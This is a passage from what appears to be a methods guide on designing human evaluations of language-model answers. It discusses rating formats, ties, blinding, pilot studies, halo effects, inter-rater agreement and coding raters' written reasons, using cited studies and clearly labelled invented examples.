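In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues tested six ways of collecting judgments at Fraunhofer, a German research organization. Four produced numbers, and the other two were written comments and interviews.

The study used eight texts, a good one and a bad one from each of four models. The texts answered a question about a passage from the organization's internal website. Twenty participants judged them for honesty, comprehensibility and eight narrower qualities. Each participant used one of the four numerical methods, with five participants per method.

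| Method | What the participant did | Average time | Overall order of the models, best first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute rating | Scored each text from 1 to 5 | 26 minutes | GPT-4, Llama 2, Luminous, Mistral |
| Agreement with a criterion | Answered yes, no or "I don't know" for each quality | 33 minutes | GPT-4, Llama 2, Luminous, Mistral |
| Best-worst scaling | Picked the best and worst of four texts | 38 minutes | GPT-4, Llama 2, Luminous, Mistral |
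| Pairwise comparison | Picked the better of two texts | 61 minutes | GPT-4, Luminous, Llama 2, Mistral |

In the overall ranking, the methods disagreed only about second place, but they differed more on particular qualities and texts. In the pairwise comparisons, Llama 2 came last for comprehensibility. Best-worst scaling ranked the eight texts for comprehensibility differently from the other three methods. The best single text came from Llama 2 in the yes/no method and from Luminous in the absolute ratings and the pairwise comparisons.

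A different group of five people used each method, so some of these differences may come from the participants. Popp and colleagues warn that the groups were too small for meaningful comparisons between models. The study is better evidence of what the methods are like to use. Three of the five people who compared pairs found it tedious or exhausting, and some began to skim. Two of the five who answered yes or no wanted an option such as "partly true". Participants didn't use the comment boxes much unless someone reminded them, and the researchers learned more from the interviews.

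Popp and colleagues recommend absolute rating as the cheapest method. They estimate that comparing four models would take 32 participants and €169 with absolute ratings, but 299 participants and €3,673 with pairwise comparisons. These estimates are rough because they come from the same small groups.

The difference in time per person also depends on the number of texts. Eight texts make 28 pairs, and each participant had to judge all of them. Systems A and B produce only one pair per question, so a rater would see 100 pairs instead of 200 single answers, and pairwise comparison may be no slower than rating each answer separately.

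Raters may agree more when they compare two answers than when they score them. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five experts judged paintings both ways, and they agreed more in their pairwise choices than in their scores on all five dimensions. Comparing two answers should likewise spare raters from deciding whether clarity deserves a 4 or a 5, though the finding about paintings may not hold for text.

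A preference between two answers doesn't show how good either one is, so an evaluator with enough resources can have raters score each answer first and compare the pairs in a later session.

Star ratings and pairwise comparisons can produce similar rankings of a whole set of models. *LLMEval*, the 2023 study whose three-star accuracy scale appeared earlier, ranked 12 models by each method, and the correlation between the two rankings was 0.94. But those models varied widely in quality, and two systems as close as A and B are harder to rank.

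A study that collects pairwise choices also needs a way to combine them into a result. LLMEval converted them into Elo ratings, which update after every comparison and give recent ones more weight. When the researchers shuffled the same 10,000 comparisons, GPT-4's rank varied between first and third. With only two systems, Elo is unnecessary, and a count of how often raters preferred each one or called a tie is enough.

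### Ties

Salinas and colleagues didn't allow ties. If two answers seemed equally good, the professor still had to choose one, even if the preference was slight. Forcing a choice gets some information from every comparison, but it also records a vote when the rater has no preference. Researchers who report forced choices should therefore state that ties weren't allowed, since readers might otherwise take every vote for a real preference.

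Allowing ties creates a different problem, because raters disagree about how small a difference must be to count as a tie. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), volunteers judged 120 pairs of answers and agreed only moderately (Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.47). Most of the disagreement was over whether to call a tie. The researchers hadn't asked for reasons, so they couldn't tell how small a difference each volunteer treated as a tie.

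Reported agreement depends on how the analyst treats ties. *MindTailor* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which people agreed with each other about 63% of the time when ties counted, and about 81% when the analysis left them out. Leaving out ties raises agreement without making the raters more reliable, because it removes many of the closest pairs and, by reducing the possible verdicts from three to two, produces more matches by chance.

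The evaluator also needs a rule for split votes. Jha tried several ways of combining two people's verdicts into one. Depending on the rule, crowdworkers and experts named opposite winners in 2.5% to 29.8% of all 10,461 comparisons. A third rater helps, but one person can still choose A, another B and the third a tie. The simplest solution is to keep every vote and report the totals.

LLMEval offered raters four options: left is better, right is better, tie, and both are bad. The "both are bad" option is worth copying because without it, two excellent answers and two useless ones both count as ties. A pilot can then show whether some dimensions produce many more ties than others.

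### Whether raters see the right answer

Showing raters the answer key helps them catch mistakes, but it also changes what their scores measure. LLMEval gave its raters hints for questions with definite answers, such as factual and mathematical ones. When raters worked without the hints in an additional experiment, their scores were 9.79% higher on average.

The researchers conclude that hints help people find factual errors, which is the most likely explanation. But a hint could also make raters too strict with correct answers that are worded differently from the hint. Average scores can't distinguish these two effects, but an evaluator could by looking at correct and incorrect answers separately. If hints only help raters catch errors, the scores of the correct answers shouldn't fall.

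No newer experiment seems to have tested such hints with human raters, and the effect may be different now. Today's models make fewer simple mistakes than those of May 2023, which leaves less for a hint to reveal, but their remaining mistakes may be harder to spot without one.

Reference material can also confuse raters about their task. Popp and colleagues' participants saw the source passage, the question and the generated text, and many were unsure at first whether to judge how faithfully the text reproduced the passage or how well it answered the question. The instructions should specify which comparison matters. *CLEV* has a useful rule that when a question has several reference answers, a response only has to match one of them fully. It also has markers write down difficult cases for discussion.

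Whether to show raters the answer key depends on what the evaluator wants to learn. Ratings made without the key show how an answer looks to someone who, like most users, doesn't know whether it is right. Showing raters the key gives a better measure of domain knowledge. The two kinds of scores aren't comparable, so a report has to state which it contains.

A rater can score all five dimensions without the key, then see the key and score domain knowledge again, without changing the first score. The difference between the two domain knowledge scores shows how much the rater missed.

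### What to hide

Raters shouldn't know which system wrote an answer. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) showed how much a name and a description can influence people. They had 162 participants each work with one of six GPT or Claude models. Each participant first read a page that introduced the model. A third read about the model they were about to use, a third read about a better model from the same family, and the rest read about a worse one.

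The participants then used the model to recreate an image, write a message about a job and invent funny acronyms. Before they started, those who expected a better model rated its intelligence 5.46 out of 7 on average, and those who expected a worse one rated it 4.79. After all three tasks, the gap was smaller but still present.

The description did not significantly affect the quality of the work, which GPT-5 scored from 1 to 5. Models that were actually stronger did lead to better results. GPT-5's scores agreed only modestly with those of human raters, but the human raters agreed no better with one another.

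Participants in this experiment rated their impression of a whole model after a long session rather than single answers, so we can't tell from it how much a visible name would change a clarity score. But even a small effect could produce the whole tenth-of-a-point difference between systems A and B, and hiding the names takes almost no effort.

Names can also appear inside the answers. If a system begins its answers with "As an assistant made by" and a company name, the evaluator should remove the phrase from the copy raters see. Giving a system the same label, such as "System 1", on every question is also a problem, because raters who liked its first few answers may begin to favour the label.

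What raters know about the study can also bias them. The volunteers in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* didn't know what the study was comparing, so they couldn't favour the result they thought the researchers wanted. The psychiatrists knew that language models had written all the answers, but not which model had written which. That is a sensible compromise when raters would guess anyway that the answers came from language models.

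Formatting is harder to deal with. Salinas and colleagues lightly standardized the typography of all answers and told the systems to keep to the usual length of the professors' answers. They kept encouraging remarks because the professors wrote them too. These choices made sense for a study of content. In a study of practical usefulness, removing one system's headings and lists would hide part of what its users get.

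When two answers in LLMEval differed by at least 300 characters, human raters preferred the longer one 51% of the time and the shorter one 9% of the time, and called a tie in the remaining cases. This doesn't prove bias, because the longer answers may have been better, but it is a reason to report the average length of each system's answers next to their ratings.

Each system's answer should also appear on the left in half of the comparisons, so that a preference for one side can't favour either system. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), one person judged a pair of answers in one order and another judged it in reverse, and their choices were often inconsistent. Because different people saw the two orders, the result doesn't separate any effect of position from ordinary disagreement.

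When raters score single answers, the program should shuffle them and keep the two answers to the same question well apart. Otherwise, a rater who has just read a very clear explanation in one may mark the other down by comparison.

Raters may recognize a system by its style, even when the evaluator is careful. An easy way to check is to ask them at the end to guess which system wrote each of a few answers. If they guess right much more often than chance, the report should say so.

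### Choices for systems A and B

The table describes the invented study of systems A and B and a possible follow-up. The three raters in the original study were general readers with no special training in science.

| Choice | Original study | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | Three general readers score all five dimensions. | General readers score relevance, interpretation and clarity. Science teachers score domain knowledge and logic. |
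| Answers on screen | One at a time, scored from 1 to 5. | The same, then both answers side by side in a later session. |
| Ties | None, because there are no comparisons. | Raters can choose "equally good" or "equally bad". |
| Answer key | Raters don't see it. Someone else marks correctness. | The same, but teachers see the key after their first scores and score domain knowledge again. |
| System names | Hidden. | Hidden, and raters guess at the end which system wrote a few answers. |
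| Order | Shuffled. | Shuffled, with each system on the left in half of the pairs. |

If the evaluator can make only one of these changes, it should probably be using teachers as raters. The general readers could judge whether an explanation about salt and ice was easy to follow, but many of them wouldn't have known that salt doesn't melt ice at −30 °C.

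## Piloting: can raters tell the dimensions apart?

A rater who has only one overall opinion of an answer will still give five scores if the form has five questions. Evaluators can check for this by running a pilot, a small trial before the main study, while the form is still easy to change.

### The steps of a pilot

For systems A and B, a pilot could go like this:

1. Choose 24 answers, half from each system, to questions that won't appear in the main study. Include some poor ones, because raters can't show that they recognize bad logic if all the logic is good.
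2. Have six people like the eventual raters score every answer on their own.
3. Mix in some answers with one deliberate fault each, and show each rater a few ordinary answers a second time.
4. Calculate how strongly the scores for each pair of dimensions correlate. A correlation of 1 means that two scores rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 means that they show no such pattern.
5. Calculate agreement separately for each dimension.
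6. Ask the raters what confused them, revise the form, and repeat the trial with new answers.

*DeanLLM* (Qian, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) used a smaller pilot. Three researchers discussed the 16 dimensions for judging feedback that language models had written on student assignments, then independently labelled 16 pieces of feedback. Their Fleiss' kappa (another measure of agreement that corrects for chance) was 0.64. They talked through their disagreements before labelling the rest of the 200 pieces.

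A trial of that size can show whether raters interpret the instructions differently, but it can't measure correlations precisely. Even with 24 answers, an observed correlation of 0.6 is compatible with a true value from about 0.26 to 0.81.

### Thirty measures that became four

Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) ran a much larger pilot for HUMAINE, a framework for comparing chatbots described in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. They gave 514 people, matched to the US population, six everyday tasks such as planning meals or following up on a job application. Each person used a different language model for each task and rated the experience on 30 measures. Seven were broad, such as helpfulness, 21 were narrower, such as accuracy, flexibility and tone, and two covered speed and repeat use.

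Petrova and colleagues then used factor analysis to see how many different things the 30 measures captured. This method identifies a small number of underlying qualities, called factors, that could explain why some measures rise and fall together. For example, if pupils who do well in algebra also tend to do well in geometry, and those who do well in spelling also tend to do well in grammar, two factors might explain all four marks. Factor analysis doesn't show whether a factor comes from the answers themselves or from the raters' general impression of them.

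The researchers had expected five factors, including one for task effectiveness and one for reasoning and understanding. But the estimated correlation between those two was 1.006. A correlation between actual scores can't exceed 1, but factor analysis estimates the correlation without the noise in the scores, and that estimate can exceed 1 when two factors are practically the same. The participants apparently didn't distinguish how well a model reasoned from how well it did the task.

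Petrova and colleagues settled on four dimensions: task performance and reasoning, communication style, fluidity of interaction, and trust, ethics and safety. For each one they report a high Cronbach's alpha, from 0.893 to 0.969. Cronbach's alpha is a different measure from Krippendorff's, and shows how consistently a group of items rises and falls together. If all items have the same spread, it depends only on the number of items, *k*, and their average correlation, *r*:

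alpha = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Suppose raters copy their overall impression into all five dimensions with small variations, so that the average correlation between dimensions is 0.8. Alpha is 4 / 4.2, or 0.95. If they copy it perfectly, alpha is 1. For dimensions that are meant to be distinct, a high alpha is therefore more of a warning than a reassurance. Alpha also rises with the number of items, so 30 items with an average correlation of only 0.3 still have an alpha of 0.93.

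A high alpha within one HUMAINE dimension is desirable because the items should measure the same thing, but it doesn't show that the four dimensions differ from one another. That requires separate evidence of what researchers call discriminant validity, and this evidence is often weak. In *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (2026), five of the six dimensions correlated significantly with at least one other.

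HUMAINE's main study offers some evidence of this kind. Its 23,404 participants in the US and UK talked to two unnamed models at once about a topic of their choice, then picked the better model or called a tie on each of the four dimensions and overall. They called a tie in 65% of comparisons on the trust, ethics and safety dimension, but in only 10% for the overall winner. So in at least 55% of comparisons, participants picked an overall winner but called a tie on trust, ethics and safety, which means they can't have been copying their overall verdict to every dimension.

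The models' rankings also differed between dimensions. Grok 3 came second for task performance and reasoning but eighth for communication style. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on every dimension, which could reflect either all-round quality or a halo effect.

Petrova and colleagues mention two possible explanations for the many ties on trust. The models may be about equally trustworthy, or an open conversation may give people little to judge trust by. Any pilot could have the second problem. If none of the questions for A and B were easy to misread, nearly every answer would get a 5 for interpretation, and the dimension would look useless even if raters understood it.

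### What raters judge instead

Statistics can show that raters treated two dimensions as one, but not what they were thinking. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had three academics evaluate answers from four chatbots over three rounds and explain their judgments. Two analysts then compared the judgments with the explanations.

In the first round, the raters scored answers from 1 to 5 on a long list of criteria. They confused correctness with depth, bias and consistency, and they confused relevance with five other criteria. Oliveira and colleagues conclude that the raters had reduced the list to a few general impressions of how complete, clear and natural an answer was.

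For the second round, the researchers removed the names of the criteria and kept only the questions, but some of the confusion persisted. Three raters judged the relevance of an answer about travel plans. The first gave it the lowest score because it had no actual train schedule, the second gave it a middling score because it had no timetable or travel costs, and the third gave it the top score without comment. The first two marked the answer down for what it left out, not for being off topic. In the third round, the raters only had to answer yes-or-no questions about errors, but they still gave different reasons for the same verdict.

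The study had three raters, all from one research team, so it can't show how common such confusion is. Both the questions and the form changed between rounds, so it isn't a fair test of which form works best. Still, asking raters for a one-line explanation of each pilot score takes little effort and can reveal wording that needs revision, such as when someone lowers "relevance" because of a missing timetable.

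### Why correlations can mislead

Scores on different dimensions can correlate highly even when raters tell the dimensions apart, because good answers tend to be good in several ways at once. A system that is strong in a subject will usually get the facts right, reason soundly and explain its answer clearly, so even a rater who judged every dimension perfectly would produce correlated scores.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) defines halo as the correlation that remains after accounting for real differences in quality. The study compared language models with trained people as markers of student essays. The people's raw scores for separate traits, such as organization, had correlations of 0.54 to 0.74. After a statistical model accounted for the quality of each essay, the correlations fell to between 0.00 and 0.26. But when the same kind of model also included the language models'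 scores, the people's correlations were 0.36 to 0.59. The raw correlations weren't evidence of halo, and the corrected ones depended heavily on whose scores the statistical model included.

Qian and colleagues also compared people's scores with a language model's. The people's scores for different dimensions were correlated, while most of the model's correlations were near zero, and they link this difference to the halo effect. That is plausible, but the people and the model mostly scored different pieces of feedback, and the model may have missed real connections between the dimensions.

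A low correlation can mislead too, because it can arise when scores hardly vary, even if raters don't judge the dimension independently. In the same study, clarity had a correlation of only 0.10 with the other content dimensions combined. Qian and colleagues attribute this to a ceiling effect, since almost all the feedback was clear and the clarity scores were too similar to correlate strongly with anything.

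With several raters per answer, an evaluator can also correlate scores across raters. Suppose one rater's clarity scores correlate at 0.7 with that rater's own domain knowledge scores, but at only 0.3 with another rater's. The extra 0.4 probably comes from the first rater's personal impression of each answer, since real quality would raise both correlations. The remaining 0.3 could reflect real quality, but a smooth style that impresses every rater would also raise the correlation across raters.

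### Answers with one planted fault

An evaluator can avoid this problem by making answers that are good in every way but one. If a fault in one dimension lowers the score for another, real quality in that other dimension can't explain the lower score.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) ran an early test of this kind in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*. They had crowdworkers mark whether answers contained each of ten types of error. Some answers were mismatched, meaning a model had written them for a different request from the one shown. A mismatched answer is obviously irrelevant, but the mismatch doesn't make it less factually accurate or more self-contradictory.

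The crowdworkers rated the mismatched answer below the other answer more than 97% of the time, so they were paying attention. They correctly marked the mismatched answers down for relevance and didn't find more repetition or formatting errors in them. But they also rated these answers as less factual and more self-contradictory. Hosking and colleagues suspect that the crowdworkers formed an overall opinion first and let it influence the separate judgments, much as an assertive tone made them less likely to notice false claims.

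The factuality ratings have another possible explanation. If a description of one vacuum cleaner appears under a request about another, a reader may take "it weighs three kilos" to be about the requested machine and judge it false. Crowdworkers were instructed to judge facts regardless of the request, but some may have found that hard. This explanation fits self-contradiction less well, so a halo effect is more likely there.

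The evaluator can test the form for systems A and B in the same way. They write six versions of an answer to each of six questions, one without faults and five with one fault each. Each of the six raters sees only one version per question, with a different kind of fault each time, because seeing two versions of the same answer would reveal the fault.

For the pasta question, the faultless version might be: "Yes, longer. Air pressure is lower in the mountains, so water boils at a lower temperature, and pasta cooks more slowly in cooler water." Each of the other five versions changes one thing.

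| Version | Change | Only this score should fall |
|---|---|---|
| Digression | Adds three true sentences about the history of pasta. | Relevance |
| Wrong question | Explains instead why bread dough rises faster in the mountains. | Interpretation |
| False fact | Adds that water boils at 50 °C at 2,000 metres. | Domain knowledge |
| Contradiction | Ends with "so take two minutes off the time on the packet". | Logic |
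| Clumsy wording | Has the same content in broken sentences. | Clarity |

Here are invented results for all six questions. Each number is the mean of six ratings.

| Version | Relevance | Interpretation | Domain knowledge | Logic | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| Digression | 2.8 | 4.7 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| Wrong question | 1.7 | 1.3 | 4.3 | 4.2 | 4.5 |
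| False fact | 4.7 | 4.7 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| Contradiction | 4.5 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| Clumsy wording | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 2.2 |

The raters could tell a digression from a misunderstanding, since the digression lowered the relevance rating by two points and hardly affected the interpretation rating. But an answer to the wrong question lowered both ratings, so the raters evidently used the everyday meaning of "relevance" instead of the form's definition.

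The false fact lowered ratings for logic as much as ratings for domain knowledge, so these raters weren't judging the reasoning separately from the facts. The contradiction is a less clean test because telling a cook to take two minutes off is itself false advice, and a rater might reasonably lower the domain knowledge rating for it. It is hard to write an answer that is faulty only in its logic, because a bad step usually leads to a false statement.

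Clumsy wording lowered ratings of domain knowledge by 0.7 points, as a halo effect would. But with only six ratings per version, a difference of less than a point could easily be chance. Confirming the effect would take a larger pilot.

Real answers of uneven quality can serve the same purpose. *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text* (Li and Chaturvedi, 2026) used them to test language models as judges. It compared texts that were about equally good on all dimensions with texts that were much better or worse on one. A judge that scores each dimension independently should match human scores equally well on both kinds. On news summaries, GPT-5.4 mini, the best judge overall, did worse on the uneven texts for all four dimensions, with a correlation with human scores about 0.2 lower.

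Li and Chaturvedi also found that human raters agreed with one another about as well on the uneven texts as on the others, so they think a halo effect is less likely in people. This is weak evidence, because raters who are all swayed by the same smooth style will agree with one another and still be wrong.

Telling judges to ignore the other dimensions made almost no difference in Li and Chaturvedi's tests. In Sunkavalli's, having language models score each dimension in a separate request roughly halved the halo effect. We don't know from either result how people would respond. People scoring one dimension at a time would have to read every answer five times, so this is probably worth trying only on the pairs of dimensions that raters mix up in the pilot.

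### Agreement on each dimension

A pilot should also show whether raters agree on each dimension. *Raw agreement*, which isn't corrected for chance, depends on whether one counts agreement among all raters or between pairs. For *Condition-Gated Reasoning for Context-Dependent Biomedical Question Answering*, Parekh, Kweon and colleagues (2026) had three people with medical expertise check the answers to 30 questions. All three gave the same verdict on 66.7% of them, but the average agreement between pairs was 77.8%.

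Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance. It equals 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected if scores were unrelated to which answer was being rated. For scores from 1 to 5, researchers often measure disagreement as the squared difference between two scores, so a 3 and a 5 count as four times the disagreement of a 4 and a 5.

This correction can make alpha surprisingly low when nearly all scores are 4 or 5. In the invented example below, two raters score ten answers.

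| | Clarity | Domain knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| First rater's scores | 5 5 5 5 5 5 5 5 4 5 | 1 1 2 2 3 4 5 5 3 4 |
| Second rater's scores | 5 5 5 5 5 5 5 5 5 4 | 1 1 2 2 3 4 5 5 4 3 |
| Raw agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Mean squared difference on the same answer | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Mean squared difference between any two of the 20 scores | 0.19 | 4.21 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | −0.06 | 0.95 |

On both dimensions, the raters differ by one point on two answers. For domain knowledge, that is tiny compared with the differences between scores picked at random. For clarity, the raters used only 4s and 5s, and one much more often than the other, so scores picked at random hardly differ either and the raters agree no better than chance. If they had used 4 and 5 equally often and still differed on two answers, alpha would be 0.62.

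Scores bunched near the top may partly explain the near-zero alpha for clarity in the study of answers about company reports.

Parekh and colleagues consider Krippendorff's alpha unreliable when scores are this lopsided, so they used Gwet's AC1 and AC2, which estimate chance agreement differently. AC1 for the clarity scores above is 0.79. But the low alpha is also useful, because it reflects the raters' disagreement about which answers were less clear. Each rater marked down one answer, and they chose different ones, so their scores show only that nearly all the answers were clear. A report should therefore give both raw agreement and alpha, and state how often raters used each score.

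Some dimensions are harder to judge than others. In Hosking and colleagues' study, rater agreement (AC1) was 0.94 on whether a model had refused to answer but 0.64 on factual errors, which take more effort to check.

Very easy cases can show whether raters are paying attention. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) added random replies and reworded human replies to the language model replies being rated. Raters scored the reworded replies highest and the random ones lowest, and agreed most about these two kinds. An evaluator should leave such cases out when calculating agreement, because they make agreement look higher than it is on ordinary answers.

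Raters also disagree with themselves, so the pilot repeats a few answers. Elangovan and colleagues cite research on recommendation systems where 65% of users changed a rating when asked again after a short interval. If raters can't reproduce their own clarity scores, there is little point in analyzing differences between raters on clarity.

Even perfect agreement between raters doesn't show that the dimensions are distinct. If six raters form the same overall impression of each answer and use it to score all five dimensions, they will agree on every dimension.

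### Merging, rewriting or keeping a dimension

The pilot may show that the scale needs changing instead of the definition. Subasic and colleagues cut their five-point scale for similarity of style to three levels after participants in two paid pilots found it confusing. They also tried having people choose the more reasonable of two replies. People struggled when both replies made sense, so on the final form, raters judged only whether a reply was reasonable.

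When the definition is the problem, examples often help more than extra rules. Elangovan and colleagues describe a three-stage method. Raters first pick out ambiguous cases, then someone labels a few of them and adds them to the instructions, and then the real rating begins. In their example, raters asked "Is there a dog in this image?" may wonder whether a toy dog, a wolf, or a partly visible dog counts.

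The following rules cover the most common pilot results.

| Pilot result | What to do |
|---|---|
| A planted fault lowers its own dimension and hardly affects the others. | Keep the dimension, even if it correlates strongly with others on ordinary answers. |
| A fault in one dimension also lowers another, or raters' explanations belong under another dimension. | Rewrite the description, add an example and test it again. |
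| Faults in either of two dimensions lower both about equally, even after a rewrite. | Merge the two. |
| Raters miss the planted fault. | Choose raters who know the subject, or check that quality against a key. |
| Raters disagree although their scores vary widely. | Rewrite the score points or train the raters. |
| Nearly every score is the same, but raters notice the planted fault. | Keep the dimension and add questions that are more likely to expose differences. |

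Two dimensions that correlate at 0.9 may still be worth keeping separate if raters can tell them apart when it matters, so a high correlation alone isn't a reason to merge them. But if raters can't tell them apart, keeping both counts the same quality twice. With five dimensions, that quality would make up two fifths of the mean rating, instead of one quarter after merging.

In the invented pilot, the relevance dimension needs rewriting. The evaluator could rename it "focus" and use the bread answer as an example of a focused text that answers the wrong question. The logic dimension needs an example of sound reasoning from a false fact. The second pilot should use new answers, because the raters will remember the old ones.

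If a false fact still lowers the logic score as much as the domain knowledge score, general readers shouldn't score the two dimensions separately. The evaluator could merge them or have the science teachers score both, but the teachers would then need their own pilot.

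## Collecting and reading the raters' reasons

A developer can't tell from a clarity score of 4 what to fix. The rater may have had trouble with a technical term, or wanted a number where the answer had only "somewhat". A *rater's reason*, a short written explanation of the score, can distinguish these cases by identifying the part of the answer the rater had in mind. It can also show that the rater misunderstood the dimension, for example by lowering the clarity score because of a digression.

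Raters can also give the same score for different reasons. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, had five experts rank research reports written by AI systems and judge the reports' separate qualities. One expert's rankings mostly followed their own judgments of relevance and coverage. Another gave more weight to whether the cited sources supported the claims. Each expert did this for only five or ten questions, so the individual profiles are rough, but the rankings alone would not have shown this difference.

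### The origin in search evaluation

People who test search engines need to know whether a web page is relevant to a query. In *Why Is That Relevant?*, McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016) paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for short online tasks, to judge the relevance of 700 pages on a four-point scale. In one version of the task, workers only chose a score. In another, they also copied two or three sentences from the page to support it. In a third, workers saw another worker's score and excerpt, then confirmed or changed the score.

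Each version produced five judgments per page. McDonnell and colleagues compared them with the official judgments from TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations, after reducing all scores to "relevant" or "not relevant".

| | Score only | Score and excerpt | Score and excerpt, then review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between workers (Fleiss' kappa) | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Match with the official judgment, one worker | 65% | 80% | 85% (with one reviewer) |
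| Match with the official judgment, five workers combined | 86% | 92% | 96% |

The improvement from the first column to the second came without anyone reading the excerpts. McDonnell and colleagues suspect that people think harder when they have to find evidence, and that cheating becomes less tempting. But workers on the site choose their own tasks, and both versions paid five cents, so careless workers may have avoided the version that took more work. If so, an evaluator with a fixed panel of three raters would gain less from asking for excerpts.

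Workers who had done 20 or more of the tasks averaged 29 seconds with the excerpt and 27 without, so the extra work took them little time. They were 8% of all workers but made about half of the judgments. Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020), in *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, mention an older study in which marking supporting phrases in film reviews doubled the time. Writing a sentence also takes longer than pasting an excerpt, so an evaluator should measure the extra time in the pilot instead of assuming it will be two seconds.

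During review, a rater's reason can expose a mistaken score. For a query about adopting a dog, one worker scored a page "definitely not relevant" but pasted an excerpt about dogs in need of a new home. The reviewer noticed the contradiction, suspected that the worker had chosen the score by accident, and changed it to "definitely relevant".

All four reviewers of a page saw the same first judgment, which could explain some of their high agreement with one another. But their judgments were also closer to the official ones than the first judgment was, and copying it couldn't have caused that improvement.

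Researchers later used the excerpt method on a larger set of 5,000 pages. *Mix and Match* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2018) reports that the judgments of about five workers per page, combined in the same way as before, matched the official judgments 81% of the time. This shows that asking for excerpts doesn't guarantee good judgments, but the drop from 92% doesn't show that excerpts had stopped helping, because the pages and topics were different.

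Official judgments need reasons too. In a pilot, McDonnell and colleagues found that workers agreed with one another and with one of the researchers, but not with the official judges. The researchers never found out why, because the official judges had recorded only scores.

### From quoted passages to counts

For systems A and B, the evaluator could collect and use reasons like this:

1. Choose 30 of the 100 questions at random. For both systems' answers to them, ask each rater to explain the clarity score.
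2. Have the rater copy the words that most affected the score and add one sentence about how they affected it.
3. Read about 50 reasons from both systems, mixed together, and write a short list of codes, which are labels for the kinds of reason that occur.
4. Have two people code the remaining reasons separately, without knowing which system wrote the answer.
5. Count how many reasons received each code, by system and by rater.
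6. Return to the answers where raters disagreed most.

With 200 answers and five dimensions, each rater gives 1,000 scores, which is too many to explain, so the plan above asks each rater for 60 reasons. Asking for reasons only when a score is low would be a mistake, because raters would soon learn that they can avoid writing by giving a 5. The reasons should also be compulsory, since Popp and colleagues found that people tend to leave optional comment boxes empty.

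McDonnell and colleagues tried several lengths of excerpt. Single keywords revealed little about a worker's thinking, while a long excerpt would have saved a reviewer hardly any reading. They settled on two or three sentences from a web page, but for a short chatbot answer, a phrase is often enough. A program can check whether a quotation occurs in the answer. Raters can't quote an omission, so the form needs an option such as "something is missing". In the search study, workers used a similar option in about 10% of cases.

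The evaluator also has to decide whether raters write the reason before or after they give the score. A rater who writes the reason first has to look for evidence before settling on a number, which probably makes the score more considered but less like an ordinary user's quick impression. A rater who scores first may write a justification for a number already chosen. If the order could affect the conclusions, the evaluator can randomly assign half of the pilot's raters to each order and compare their scores.

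Either way, the scores may not be comparable with those from the original study of A and B, whose raters gave no reasons. Raters who know they will have to explain a score may read more carefully from the start.

*The Human-Authorship Halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2026) offers a useful model for the code list. Haverals and Martin used six codes to sort the explanations AI models gave for choosing one literary passage over another. The codes include following a formal rule, sounding natural, and being easy to follow, and one explanation can receive several. The coders also recorded which passage each argument favoured. Codes for A and B likewise need to show whether a reason is praise or a complaint, because "short" can be either. The list should also have a code for reasons that belong under another dimension, and one for reasons too empty to use, such as "it was fine".

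The two coders shouldn't see the score or whether the answer was correct, because either could influence how they interpret an ambiguous comment. They should calculate their agreement before discussing any differences. In *SurveyReview* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), annotators turned 1,630 peer reviews of scientific survey papers into scores and supporting reasons on four dimensions. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.74 on 280 cases that more than one person annotated, which gives an idea of what agreement is achievable.

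About 71% of the scores in that collection were negative. Peer reviewers are supposed to look for faults, so the share may be lower among ordinary raters. Even so, explanations of high scores will probably be less specific than complaints.

The evaluator should keep the raters' original comments and, if possible, publish them with the counts so that readers can check the summary. Summaries of comments can be wrong, as one was in a study of min-p, a method for choosing a language model's next word.

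### Six reasons for a clarity score of 4

In this invented example, three general readers each explain one clarity score for system A and one for system B. The questions are whether pasta takes longer to cook in the mountains, why bread goes stale faster in the fridge, and why a metal spoon feels colder than a wooden one in the same room. All six scores are 4. The coders don't see the first column.

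| System | Words the rater copied | Rater's reason | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "a lower saturation temperature" | "I had to guess what this means." | hard wording |
| A | "retrogradation of the starch" | "Nobody explains this word." | hard wording |
| A | "metal, which conducts heat better than wood, which insulates, draws" | "I lost the thread and read it again." | hard wording |
| B | "allow somewhat longer" | "Easy to read, but is that one minute or ten?" | vague |
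| B | "the cold affects its structure" | "Affects it how?" | vague |
| B | "remember to oil wooden spoons" | "Clear, but I didn't ask about that." | belongs under relevance |

Both systems have a mean rating of 4.0, but they need different fixes. System A's answers need explanations of their terms and simpler sentences, while system B's need to be more specific. A developer who saw only the means might try to simplify the writing in both, which wouldn't help B.

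The last reason shows that the rater misapplied the dimension. Digressions count under relevance, so the clarity score should have been a 5, which would make B's mean 4.33. The evaluator still shouldn't change the score.

If a rater calls an answer vague because it leaves out an important fact, the comment could be coded as either "vague" or domain knowledge. The coders need a rule for this, such as using "vague" only when the rater couldn't tell what a phrase in the answer meant.

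Six reasons are enough to show how the method works but not to establish a difference between the systems. Even if the codes had nothing to do with the systems, all three "hard wording" reasons would be about the same system one time in ten. With a larger sample, the analyst would also need to check that the pattern doesn't come from a single rater.

### Raters have their own habits of explanation

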